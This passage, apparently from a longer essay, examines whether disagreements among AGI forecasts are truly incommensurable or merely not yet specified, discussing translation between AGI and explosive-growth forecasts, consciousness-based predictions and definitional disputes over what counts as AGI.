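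Fisher and Severini (2025) go further in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change, not material disagreements about the technology. This may well explain why one forecaster in the worked example says 0.4 and the other 0.1, but evidence might still change their minds. If AGI arrived in 2029, the two would expect different levels of investment, hiring and productivity in the early 2030s, and they could write those expectations down now. A dozen of these intermediate forecasts might show which probability was right, which a single outcome in 2040 couldn't do.

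### Incommensurable, or not yet specified?

In the sense derived from Kuhn and Feyerabend, two forecasts are incommensurable only if no common measure or rule of translation connects them. Forecasts of HLMI and Karnofsky's work test are not incommensurable, since one date limits the other. Nobody has specified the gap between the two dates, but a forecaster could do so now.

Forecasts can also be translated between AGI and explosive growth, and the calculation that gave 23.4 percent is a rule for doing so. The result is uncertain because the weakest input is a guess about the economy, but that uncertainty doesn't make translation impossible.

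Most of the pairs without an accepted link are "not yet specified". Huang could publish a test, and Shah and colleagues could replace "plausible" with a number. The length of the delay is better described as "unsettled", because people can specify it precisely and still disagree.

That leaves cases like Searle's, which concern consciousness. Two people who agree about everything a machine does can't work out from its behavior when it will be conscious unless they share a test for consciousness or a theory of what produces it. "Incommensurable" is a reasonable description of such forecasts, at least for now, but few of the forecasts that funders and governments rely on depend on consciousness.

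The dispute between Joscha Bach and the four *Nature* authors over how much text a model reads is not another such case, because they disagree about which achievement deserves the name "AGI". All five could forecast when a model will reach today's level after reading only as much as a person does, and they might even name the same year. They would still disagree about whether AGI had arrived before then.
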